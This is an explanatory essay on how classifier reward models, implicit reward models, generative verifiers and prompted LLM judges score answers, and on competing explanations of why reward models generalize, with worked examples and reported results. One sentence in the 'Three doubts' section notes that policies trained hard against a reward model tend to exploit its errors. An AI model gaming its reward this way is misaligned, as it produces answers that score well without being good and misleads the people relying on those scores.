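# Generative verifiers and language-model judges: does training to discriminate explain why reward models generalize?

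## Four ways to make a language model judge an answer

A reward model scores or ranks answers. Developers nearly always build one from a language model, and they use it to pick the best of several answers and to train other language models. Both uses require scores that stay reliable on answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Reward models often score such answers better than a language model that was trained on the same data to produce good answers and is then also used as a scorer. One explanation is that a reward model is a classifier, so it only has to tell good answers from bad ones. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports a conjecture that this is easier to learn than writing a good answer. A generative verifier, however, is a language model that writes its judgment token by token, and developers often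 train it as they would train a model to answer. If reward models generalized because they are classifiers, generative verifiers should generalize worse. Yet the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) rates generative reward models as more robust than classifiers on unfamiliar data, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) names classifiers in particular among the reward models that still struggle with such data.

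### How language models learn to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, that represents the text so far. A matrix turns the hidden state into one number for each token in the vocabulary (the token's logit), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write, the model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

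$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

The model is trained by next-token prediction, which adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually comes next in the training text more probable. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the same loss but use a much smaller collection of prompts with good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that they also leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them.

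A language model that produces answers is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference data consists of prompts with two answers each and a record of which answer a person, or sometimes another model, preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, collect preferences, and fit a reward model to them. They then have the policy write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the *reference model*, a frozen earlier copy of the policy, because the reward model is accurate only on answers fairly similar to those it was trained on.

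### A wrong solution for the judges to score

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a grade-school problem that can illustrate all four kinds of judge. Tim replaces a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month with streaming services. Netflix costs 10 dollars, and Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but he gets 20% off those two for bundling them. How much does he save?

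The bundle costs 16 dollars, the three services together cost 26, and Tim saves 34. A language model's solution instead prices the bundle at 8 dollars, as if the two bundled services cost 10 dollars together, so it gets a total of 18 and a saving of 42. The rest of the solution follows correctly from this error, so the text reads well. Here $x$ denotes the problem and $y$ denotes this solution.

### The classifier reward model

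To make a classifier reward model, developers take a language model and replace its output layer, the matrix that produces a logit for every token, with a layer that produces a single number. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the score is

$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden state after the last token of the solution and $u$ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It writes nothing. Whatever it has to go on about Tim's bundle has to be present in that one hidden state.

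Training needs a loss, and which loss depends on the data. Where each solution carries a label, $z=1$ for correct and $z=0$ for incorrect, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy. The sigmoid function $\sigma(r)=1/(1+e^{-r})$ first squeezes the score into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1, and then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\big[\,z\log p+(1-z)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained in this way gave Tim's wrong solution a score of 0.999, meaning it was nearly certain to be right. If the solution had been a training example, the loss would have been about 6.9, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5, and training would have lowered the score sharply. (Their classifier uses the logit of a reserved token instead of a new layer, but the calculation is equivalent because a token's logit is also a weighted sum of the hidden state.) Some classifiers of this kind are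 trained to predict the final label at every token of the solution, and they average the results.

Where the data consists of preferences, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry loss. The underlying model of comparisons gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made, with $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

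$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the correct solution to Tim's problem scores 1 and the wrong one scores 3. The model then gives the right ordering a probability of 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. Swapping the scores reduces the loss to 0.13. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, so a Bradley–Terry score of 3 has no meaning by itself, whereas the cross-entropy classifier's 0.999 is the estimated probability that one particular solution is correct. Lambert clarifies that a model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution is still a Bradley–Terry model, even though the pairs come from correctness labels.

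### The implicit reward model

An implicit reward model is a policy put to work as a scorer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to read a reward off one without adding any layer:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a positive constant. An answer's reward is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

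The formula comes out of the reinforcement learning set-up described above. There the policy should maximize its average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of its distance from the reference model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The policy that does this best has a known form,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

in which $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the log ratio plus a leftover term, $\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute that term in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry loss contains only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the term cancels. Developers can therefore put the log ratio straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on preference data, with no separate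 reward model and no reinforcement learning. The loss is the same one that trains a classifier. Only the way of computing $r$ differs.

In an invented example based on Tim's problem, the wrong solution has a log probability of −40 under the reference model and −42 under the policy, and $\beta$ is 0.1, so its reward is −0.2. If the correct solution's log probability rises from −39 to −37, its reward is +0.2, and the two rewards together give the right ordering a probability of 0.60. The reward depends only on the change in a solution's log probability, not on how probable the solution is in absolute terms. The log ratio is a sum with one term for each token, so "Netflix" contributes to the wrong solution's score in the same way as the mistaken "8". Because the scorer is still a policy, raising an answer's reward means making the policy more likely to write it.

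### The generative verifier

A generative verifier keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and takes its score from the probability of a word. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the input is the problem, the solution and a question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is

$$r_{\mathrm{direct}}(x,y)=\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I)$$

A direct verifier writes its verdict first. Its developers train it to write "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. They then rank solutions by the probability the model assigns to "Yes", which also reflects its confidence and so can rank two solutions that both get a "Yes".

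A reasoning verifier writes a check of the solution first. Call that text $v$. The model draws it token by token from its own probabilities, and the score then depends on it:

$$r_{\mathrm{reason}}(x,y)=\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v,I),\qquad v\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,y)$$

(The formula omits an instruction to verify step by step, which precedes $v$.) A second run would produce a different check and perhaps a different score, so Zhang and colleagues draw 32 checks and average the 32 probabilities, which they call majority voting. On Tim's solution, the verifier went through the steps, marked the 8-dollar bundle as incorrect, worked out the price as 16 dollars and wrote "No". Its averaged score was 0.0015, compared with the classifier's 0.999. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to showcase the method, so it isn't evidence of how often the two disagree. The difference could arise because a reasoning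 verifier can write out the bundle's price and then use that result, while a direct verifier gives its verdict immediately after reading the solution.

### The prompted judge

A prompted judge is a general language model that has been given instructions for the task but no training for it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and distinguished three forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a mark. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a model solution, which for Tim's problem would contain the answer, 16 dollars. Their pairwise prompt instructs the judge to assess qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth impartially, not to be swayed by the answers' length or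 order, and to give a short explanation before its final verdict in a fixed format. Judges still tend to favour one position, so Zheng and colleagues run each comparison twice with the answers swapped and count a win only when both runs agree.

The simplest score is the verdict as written. For a yes-or-no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a finer one:

$$r_{\mathrm{judge}}(x,y)=\frac{Q_{\text{Yes}}}{Q_{\text{Yes}}+Q_{\text{No}}}$$

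where $Q_{\text{Yes}}$ is the combined probability, at the point where the verdict is due, of all the tokens that express a "Yes" (such as "Yes" and "yes"), and $Q_{\text{No}}$ is the same for "No". If the tokens for "Yes" have a total probability of 0.54 and those for "No" 0.36, the score is 0.6. The division matters because an untrained judge may put some of its probability on words that are no verdict at all. Someone who records only the written "Yes" keeps one bit of this and can no longer tell a 0.6 from a 0.99.

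Marks on a scale raise the same issue. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compare two ways of reading a mark from 1 to $K$: the most probable mark (the mode), and the average of all marks $k$ weighted by their probabilities $q(k)$,

$$r_{\mathrm{mean}}(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}k\,q(k)$$

Suppose a judge marks solutions on a scale up to 9. For Tim's wrong solution, it gives a probability of 0.5 to a mark of 8, 0.2 to 9 and 0.3 to 2. For the correct solution, it gives 0.6 to 8 and 0.4 to 9. The most likely mark is 8 for both, so scoring by the mode produces a tie. Scoring by the mean gives the correct solution the higher score, 8.4 against 6.4.

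Apart from the division, a prompted judge's yes-or-no score is the same as a direct verifier's, and the two judges differ in their training. "No training" here means only that the prompted judge was not trained to judge. Zheng and colleagues point out that general chat models have often already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so human preferences have shaped them as policies.

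### Selecting answers and testing on unfamiliar ones

All four kinds of score can drive *best-of-N*. A policy writes $N$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the top one:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{j\in\{1,\dots,N\}} r(x,y_j)$$

Best-of-N does not change the policy. It returns the highest-scoring answer, so it fails whenever a wrong answer scores above all the correct ones. Suppose a policy writes four solutions to Tim's problem, and a classifier gives the three correct ones 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 and the wrong one 0.999. Best-of-4 then returns the wrong one.

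Researchers more often report *static accuracy*, the share of pairs in a fixed test set that a reward model puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues define it, for a set $S$ of prompts with a better and a worse answer, as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+)=r(x,y^-)]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Guessing at random yields 0.5. The prompted judge above would get half a point for Tim's pair by the mode and a full point by the mean. The measure takes in order alone, so a lead of a thousandth counts for as much as a lead of ten.

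A reward model generalizes if it stays accurate when the test answers differ from the training answers. They can differ in more than one way. In a *token-level shift*, the wording changes but the meaning stays familiar. Razin and colleagues produce such shifts by having a language model paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. For example, if a reward model has learned to mark down "the bundle costs 8 dollars", rewording the same mistake as "together, the two services come to eight dollars after the discount" is a small token-level shift. In a *domain shift*, the subject changes, as when a reward model trained on preferences about everyday chat has to judge whether code works.

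Whether a test involves a domain shift or a token-level shift depends on the training data. Razin and colleagues count the mathematics questions in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, as a domain shift for a model trained on chat and as a token-level shift for one trained on other mathematics problems. Lin and colleagues instead distinguish *prompt shift*, which changes the questions, for instance from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, from *response shift*, which keeps the questions and takes the answers from another model. Response shift resembles a token-level shift, but the new answers differ in their mistakes as well as their wording, and either difference can cause a reward model to make errors.

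## The case that training to discriminate makes judgments generalize

A classifier reward model and an implicit reward model can be trained on the same data with the same loss and still have different things to learn. The classifier only has to score good answers above bad ones, whereas everything the implicit reward model learns about quality also changes what it would write. If the rule for telling good answers from bad ones is simpler than the rule for writing good ones, the classifier should need fewer examples to learn its rule and should make fewer mistakes on answers unlike those examples. A policy that learns from the classifier's scores should benefit too. This argument depends on the classifier having to learn only how to discriminate, rather than on the discriminative loss, which both models share.

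### What implicit reward models lose on unfamiliar answers

Lin and colleagues compared the two scorers. They fine-tuned three chat models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on one preference dataset at a time, once as a classifier and once as an implicit reward model using direct preference optimization (DPO). The training datasets were HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where people chose the better answers, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. Each scorer then ranked held-out answers from its own dataset and answers from five others.

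On the unfamiliar datasets, the implicit reward models were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. The classifier was ahead in 52% of the experiments on familiar data and in more than 90% of those on unfamiliar data. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent, and its first row gives averages over all nine combinations of model and training set.

| Model and training set | Familiar data: classifier | Familiar data: implicit | Unfamiliar data: classifier | Unfamiliar data: implicit |
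|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 76.6 | 76.7 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B, HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B, HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |

The classifiers' advantage of about three points is small next to the ten points they lose on unfamiliar data. Still, the Gemma-7B row is good evidence for the view. The implicit reward model in that row was clearly better on familiar answers but worse on unfamiliar ones, so the classifier's lead on unfamiliar answers cannot come from a better fit to the training distribution.

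The pattern has exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, the Gemma-2B implicit reward model beat the classifier by about a point on two of the five unfamiliar datasets and by 60.1 to 56.3 on RewardBench. After training on either of the other two datasets, the classifier scored more than five points higher on RewardBench. Lin and colleagues suspect that RewardBench's chat questions resemble the Arena data. If so, the implicit reward model did well where the shift was mild. When they tested response shift and prompt shift separately on Gemma-2B, the classifier did better on both.

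A last experiment used the scores to further train a policy. A Gemma-2B policy already trained with DPO wrote eight answers to each new prompt. A scorer picked the best and the worst, and DPO continued on those pairs. The policy started with a win rate of 10.09% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Two rounds of training raised this to 11.13% with the implicit reward model as scorer and to 13.86% with the classifier. This is one small model, but as the view predicts, the scorer that holds up better on new answers also trained the better policy.

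### Fresh answers without fresh preferences

Research on fine-tuning policies supports the same conclusion, though less directly than later authors have suggested. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared methods that learn only from a fixed set of preferences with methods that keep drawing new answers from the policy and score them with a reward model. In one synthetic task, the true reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting policy seldom wrote. Policies improved faster the more often they drew new answers. In another task, the true reward favoured answers of average length, which the starting policy already wrote, and drawing new answers more often hardly mattered. The benefit in the first task is surprising because the reward model had learned from the same preferences that the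 other methods used, so the new answers added no human judgments.

Tajwar and colleagues' experiments show that learning from a reward model's scores can beat learning from the preferences alone, but they leave the reason open. One possible explanation is that the reward model judged correctly in regions where a policy trained on the same data would have gone wrong. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) find this assumption implicit in the argument. But Tajwar and colleagues never compared a classifier with an implicit reward model, and they list the effect of reward-model quality among their open questions. The best answers in their tasks were rare under the starting policy but may still have been familiar to the reward model. In fact, they conclude that sampling new answers works only if the preference data covers a wider range of answers than the starting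 policy does.

### Why the detour should gain nothing

Developers can train a policy on preferences directly, with DPO, or in two stages, by fitting a reward model and then training the policy on its scores. Swamy and colleagues set out to explain the benefit of the two-stage route, starting from a proof that there should be none. Fitting a reward model can't add to the information about human preferences in the dataset, and may lose some of it. Scoring newly sampled answers with that model doesn't restore any.

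Their main theorem makes this exact. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent and $\Pi$ the set of policies that the language model can represent. In the simplest version there is no reference model, and the policy instead gets a bonus for its entropy $\mathbb{H}(\pi)$, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The two-stage route computes

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r),\qquad \hat\pi_{\mathrm{two}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{H}(\pi)$$

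and the direct route computes

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{direct}}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\log\pi)$$

Now assume that $\mathcal{R}$ consists of exactly the functions $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for the policies in $\Pi$. Then the first stage and the direct route solve the same minimization problem over the same functions, so $\hat r=\log\hat\pi_{\mathrm{direct}}$. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which equals $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{direct}}$, so reinforcement learning produces the same policy as the direct route.

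For example, suppose Tim's cable problem had only two possible solutions and people preferred the correct one in 80% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward model scores the correct solution $\log 4\approx1.39$ higher than the wrong one. The best policy for that reward makes the correct solution $e^{1.39}=4$ times as likely as the wrong one, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. DPO without a reference model fits the difference in log probability to $\log 4$, so it gives the same probabilities.

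The theorem holds for any number of preference pairs, whatever they cover, as long as the optimization is exact. A second version includes a reference model and also assumes that the language model can represent the best policies. The assumption about $\mathcal{R}$ and $\Pi$ looks reasonable at first, because developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network.

### The summarization experiments

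Training a classifier first did help in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. The classifier and the policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same 92,900 preference pairs, and the classifier had only one extra linear layer. Both routes trained the policy with DPO. On the direct route, DPO used the human preferences. On the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the classifier ranked them, and DPO used those at the top and bottom of the ranking.

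GPT-4o judged the results on 600 held-out posts, and the two-stage policies' win rate was roughly 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of preference data. A policy already trained with DPO also improved after an extra round in which a classifier trained on the same pairs ranked its summaries. To check that the policies were not just exploiting GPT-4o's biases, Swamy and colleagues also computed the training objective that the two routes share, and the extra round improved that too.

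Swamy and colleagues then considered several explanations for the gap that don't involve how well reward models generalize. Nearly tripling the number of prompts on which the policy wrote summaries barely changed its win rate, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimization easier even if they add no information. A classifier trained on summaries from a single policy, with GPT-4o's choices as labels, still improved the DPO policy, which counts against the idea that the gap arises because classifiers can use more varied data than policies can. Weaker regularization toward the reference model could not account for the gap, because both routes used the same regularizer. They concede that each of these factors may contribute.

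### Three doubts about "reward models generalize better"

Swamy and colleagues had three doubts about the remaining explanation, which Lin and colleagues' results suggest. First, policies trained hard against a reward model tend to exploit its errors, so reward models do not seem to generalize very well. Second, it is unclear why two models that start from the same checkpoint and are trained on the same data should generalize differently. Third, the usual comparison between a DPO reward model and a classifier changes two things at once. The DPO model adds up a score for every token instead of scoring the whole answer, and it also measures each score relative to the reference model.

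To separate these two changes, Swamy and colleagues trained a token-wise reward model that used the score $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, with no reference model. On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, the whole-answer classifier did best, the token-wise model came next and the DPO reward model came last. Spreading the score over tokens thus lowered accuracy, and adding the reference model lowered it further.

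They then used all three for best-of-N on summaries written either by the starting policy or by the DPO policy. As $N$ grew, the three ranked in the same order as before. Swamy and colleagues call this a perfect correlation and suggest that a classifier with a wider margin on familiar answers also separates unfamiliar ones better. If so, the question is why the classifier is better on *familiar* answers.

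The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only three kinds of reward model and the new summaries were of the same sort of Reddit post as before. It therefore tests new answers but not new subjects. Lin and colleagues' results also fit it badly. Their two scorers performed about equally well on familiar data but differed on unfamiliar data, and with Gemma-7B their order reversed. Evidently, a classifier can hold up better on new answers without being more accurate on the old ones.

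### Simpler verifiers and a smaller search

Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognizing one. In their maze example, a model can learn a reward just by seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to learn a policy it needs to know the best direction at every cell.

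The same asymmetry holds for text. For any reward $r$, the best policy (again with an entropy bonus) chooses each token according to a value that takes in every possible way of finishing the answer:

$$Q(x,y_{\le k})=\log\sum_{y'\text{ that begins with }y_{\le k}}e^{\,r(x,y')}$$

These values are the policy's logits, up to a constant that the softmax cancels. A token-wise reward model trained on preferences is therefore learning $Q$, although its loss is computed only on complete answers. In the cable problem, a classifier can read the whole solution and then check the price of the bundle, whereas a policy that has written "the bundle costs" must already predict which next token leads to good solutions. One can compute $Q$ from $r$, but only by solving a reinforcement learning problem, so the two can contain the same information and still differ greatly in complexity.

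By this argument, a generative verifier should share the classifier's advantage, because it also reads a finished answer and never has to write a good one. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's output layer.

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. In their experiments the reward model and the policy are the same network, so there are as many candidate reward functions as candidate policies, and the textbook reason for needing fewer examples (fewer candidates to rule out) does not apply. They rely instead on the observation that large networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions when those fit the data. Researchers have proposed several causes for this tendency, and Swamy and colleagues do not choose among them.

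If the tendency holds, the first stage picks a reward function from a small set of simple ones, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$. The second stage can then reach only policies that are optimal for one of those rewards, whereas DPO searches all the policies in $\Pi$. A further theorem shows that the two-stage route yields the same policy as a direct fit restricted to those optimal policies, provided that the network can represent them exactly. Training a reward model first imposes this restriction, which nobody has a practical way to impose on DPO directly. The 2026 conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* adds that the smaller search requires less data.

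Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation in three ways.

- **Size of the reward model.** If summaries are easy to judge, a small model should be enough to judge them. Reward models much smaller than the policy did about as well in best-of-N as reward models of the policy's own size, and much larger ones did no better. This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if noise in the preference data put the same ceiling on every size.
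- **Easier generation.** With summaries of only two words, a policy has almost nothing to plan, so $r$ and $Q$ should be about equally complex. An extra round with the classifier's scores then raised the win rate of the DPO policy by about one point at most.
- **Harder verification.** Here the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the right order. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows it can simply write it out. The extra round with the classifier brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO brought a little.

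The two-word test is stronger evidence than the ROUGE-L result because the explanation predicted in advance that a persistent gap would close, and it nearly did. But very short answers also leave little room for saying the same thing in different words, so an explanation based on wording could make a similar prediction. In the ROUGE-L test, the classifier was probably a poor judge, because a model can hardly guess the reference summary of a post. Scores from a poor judge would fail to help under nearly any explanation.

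### Replies and further theory

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two-stage route with DPO when the reward model, the policy or both are too weak. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best policy, the two-stage route is never worse than DPO and is sometimes strictly better, even if DPO gets fresh samples with true preference labels. If the policy is adequate but the reward model is too weak, the order reverses. If both are too weak in equivalent ways, the two perform equally well, which extends the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved.

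Shi and colleagues confirmed the first two cases on GPT-2-Large, an old model with 774 million parameters. With a perfect reward and half of the policy's layers frozen, the two-stage route outperformed DPO. DPO did better when they trained only the last block and the output layer of the reward model. Training to discriminate is therefore no advantage when the resulting reward model is poor.

They also supply what the simplicity argument lacked, a case in which two models of the same size provably need different amounts of data. Answers in this case have two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model that looks for a solution with few features has an error of order

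$$\frac{k\log d}{n}$$

after $n$ preference pairs, while the error of DPO cannot fall below the order of $d/n$ once $n$ is large. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and leaving out constants, that is 69 against 1,000, so DPO would need about 14 times as many pairs. The reason is the one that Swamy and colleagues gave. The policy's choice of a first token has to take account of what the second will be worth, and this mixes all the other features into a reward that depended on ten.

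The 14-fold advantage is for a method that limits the number of features directly, which usually requires too much computation. For the efficient alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ for the large $n$ at which their bound on DPO applies. Developers don't train reward models by either method, so the more practical evidence is again from GPT-2-Large. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers and DPO reward models on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, and the classifiers outperformed the reward models as the number of pairs fell.

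*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) describes a robot that chooses its actions by best-of-N, with a learned verifier as the scorer. The paper justifies this design with a theorem by Setlur and colleagues about learning from experts who solve the same task in different ways. If a policy imitates the experts, its shortfall from the best reward shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{1/n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data. With a verifier, the shortfall shrinks like $1/n$. A hundred times as much data would thus cut the first shortfall by a factor of 10 at most and the second by a factor of 100. The theorem supports the general idea that verifiers are easier to learn, but it is less relevant to DPO, which does more than imitate because it learns from rejected answers as well as good ones.

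In both the theory and the small experiments, a model that scores whole answers *can* have the easier task. Researchers still dispute whether this is why classifiers do better on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues also find that implicit reward models often generalize worse, but they attribute this to the models' reliance on the exact tokens of an answer and reject the idea that the models struggle because they must learn to generate.

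## The case that generative verifiers refute this

Generative verifiers learn by next-token prediction, as policies do. If reward models handle unfamiliar answers well because of a special discriminative objective, generative verifiers should handle them about as badly as implicit reward models do. Researchers who reject that explanation report that generative verifiers judge as well as classifiers or better, especially on unfamiliar data. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) conclude from such a comparison in *GRAM* that generative models generalize better, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a classifier does not use the language model's ability to generate text. On this view, good judgment draws on what the language model can already do, so generalization cannot come from a special objective.

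This conflicts with only part of the case for classifiers, because Swamy and colleagues' explanation also covers generative verifiers. Generative verifiers could refute the narrower claim that classifiers generalize because of their output layer or loss. Direct verifiers are a better test of that claim than reasoning verifiers, which may perform better because they write out a check.

### Training a verifier to write its reasons

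A direct verifier needs only labelled solutions, and Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. A reasoning verifier also needs a rationale for each training solution, which is the written check that comes before the verdict. Human rationales are expensive, so a language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote them. The obvious method, asking the model to verify each solution step by step and keeping the rationales whose verdict matches the known label, lets through many poor rationales because a model that merely guesses will match half the labels.

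Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave Gemini a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution that reached the correct final answer. In Tim's cable problem, the reference has a 16-dollar bundle and the solution under review has an 8-dollar one, so Gemini could find the mistake by comparing them. The researchers then discarded rationales with the wrong verdict. They also kept a solution only if more than half of its rationales agreed with the automatic answer checker, because the checker sometimes mislabels solutions and a solution can reach the right number by wrong steps.

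Finally, they trained the verifier to write the rationale and then the verdict without seeing the reference solution that Gemini had been given, so it had to learn to find mistakes without that help. Its score at test time was the average over 32 rationales, as described earlier.

### From grade-school problems to college mathematics

Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters as verifiers on about 7,200 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions to each. They then tested the verifiers on new grade-school problems, 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In each test, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions and the verifier chose among them.

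These are results from 2024, with models that are now weak. On GSM8K, best-of-16 with the reasoning verifier solved 93.4% of the problems, while Gemini alone solved 73%. With a classifier the figure was about 91%, according to Liu and colleagues, who read it off a chart. The gap was wider on the competition problems, at 44.6% to about 39%. The MMLU results, in percent of questions answered correctly, show how the lead changed with difficulty:

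| Subject | Gemini alone | With the classifier | With the reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The reasoning verifier's lead over the classifier grew from half a point to 3.5 points when the questions were further from grade-school arithmetic, as the view predicts. However, MMLU has only 100 test questions in each of the two hardest subjects, so the lead there amounts to three or four questions. The classifier also generalized well. On abstract algebra, it improved on Gemini alone by 12.1 points, compared with 15.6 for the reasoning verifier.

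The most quoted figure is that the reasoning verifier matched the classifier's best-of-32 result on the competition problems with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or about five. But it wrote 32 rationales for each solution, about 160 in total, while the classifier read each of its 32 solutions once. On college mathematics, a single rationale per solution was enough to beat the classifier, so some of the advantage remains without voting across rationales. Later researchers have compared the two kinds of judge using equal compute.

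The direct verifiers stood out much less. Zhang and colleagues describe them as comparable to classifiers or slightly better, although clearly better than policies trained with DPO and used as scorers. Next-token prediction therefore didn't reduce accuracy, which is enough to show that a classifier's output layer isn't necessary, but it also improved accuracy very little. This is unsurprising, because a direct verifier's loss is almost the same as a classifier's. If "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, the negative logarithm of the probability of "Yes" equals $-\log\sigma(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}})$, where the $z$ are the two logits, and this is the classifier's binary cross-entropy.

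### What the reasoning verifier had and the classifier lacked

The comparison was fair in several respects. The classifier and the verifiers started from the same Gemma models and learned from the same labelled solutions. Zhang and colleagues also tried many learning rates and regularization settings for the classifier, more than for the verifiers, so poor tuning of the classifier is unlikely to explain the difference in their results.

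The generative verifiers had more information to learn from than the classifier, which learned only whether each solution was correct. The reasoning verifier also learned from rationales that Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than Gemma, wrote after seeing reference solutions. Both generative verifiers were also trained to write correct solutions. The content of the rationales clearly mattered, since verifiers trained on rationales written without a reference solution did significantly worse. Training on several rationales per solution also worked better than training on one.

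Two string-manipulation tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically, show what good rationales can add. A program wrote the rationales, so they contained no errors. They also taught a procedure, for example by spelling out "J a c o b" before asking whether its last letter is "b". After training on lists of two to four words, the reasoning verifier nearly matched a perfect verifier on lists of five or six. A classifier trained only on the labels "correct" and "incorrect" would have to discover such a procedure and carry it out without writing anything down.

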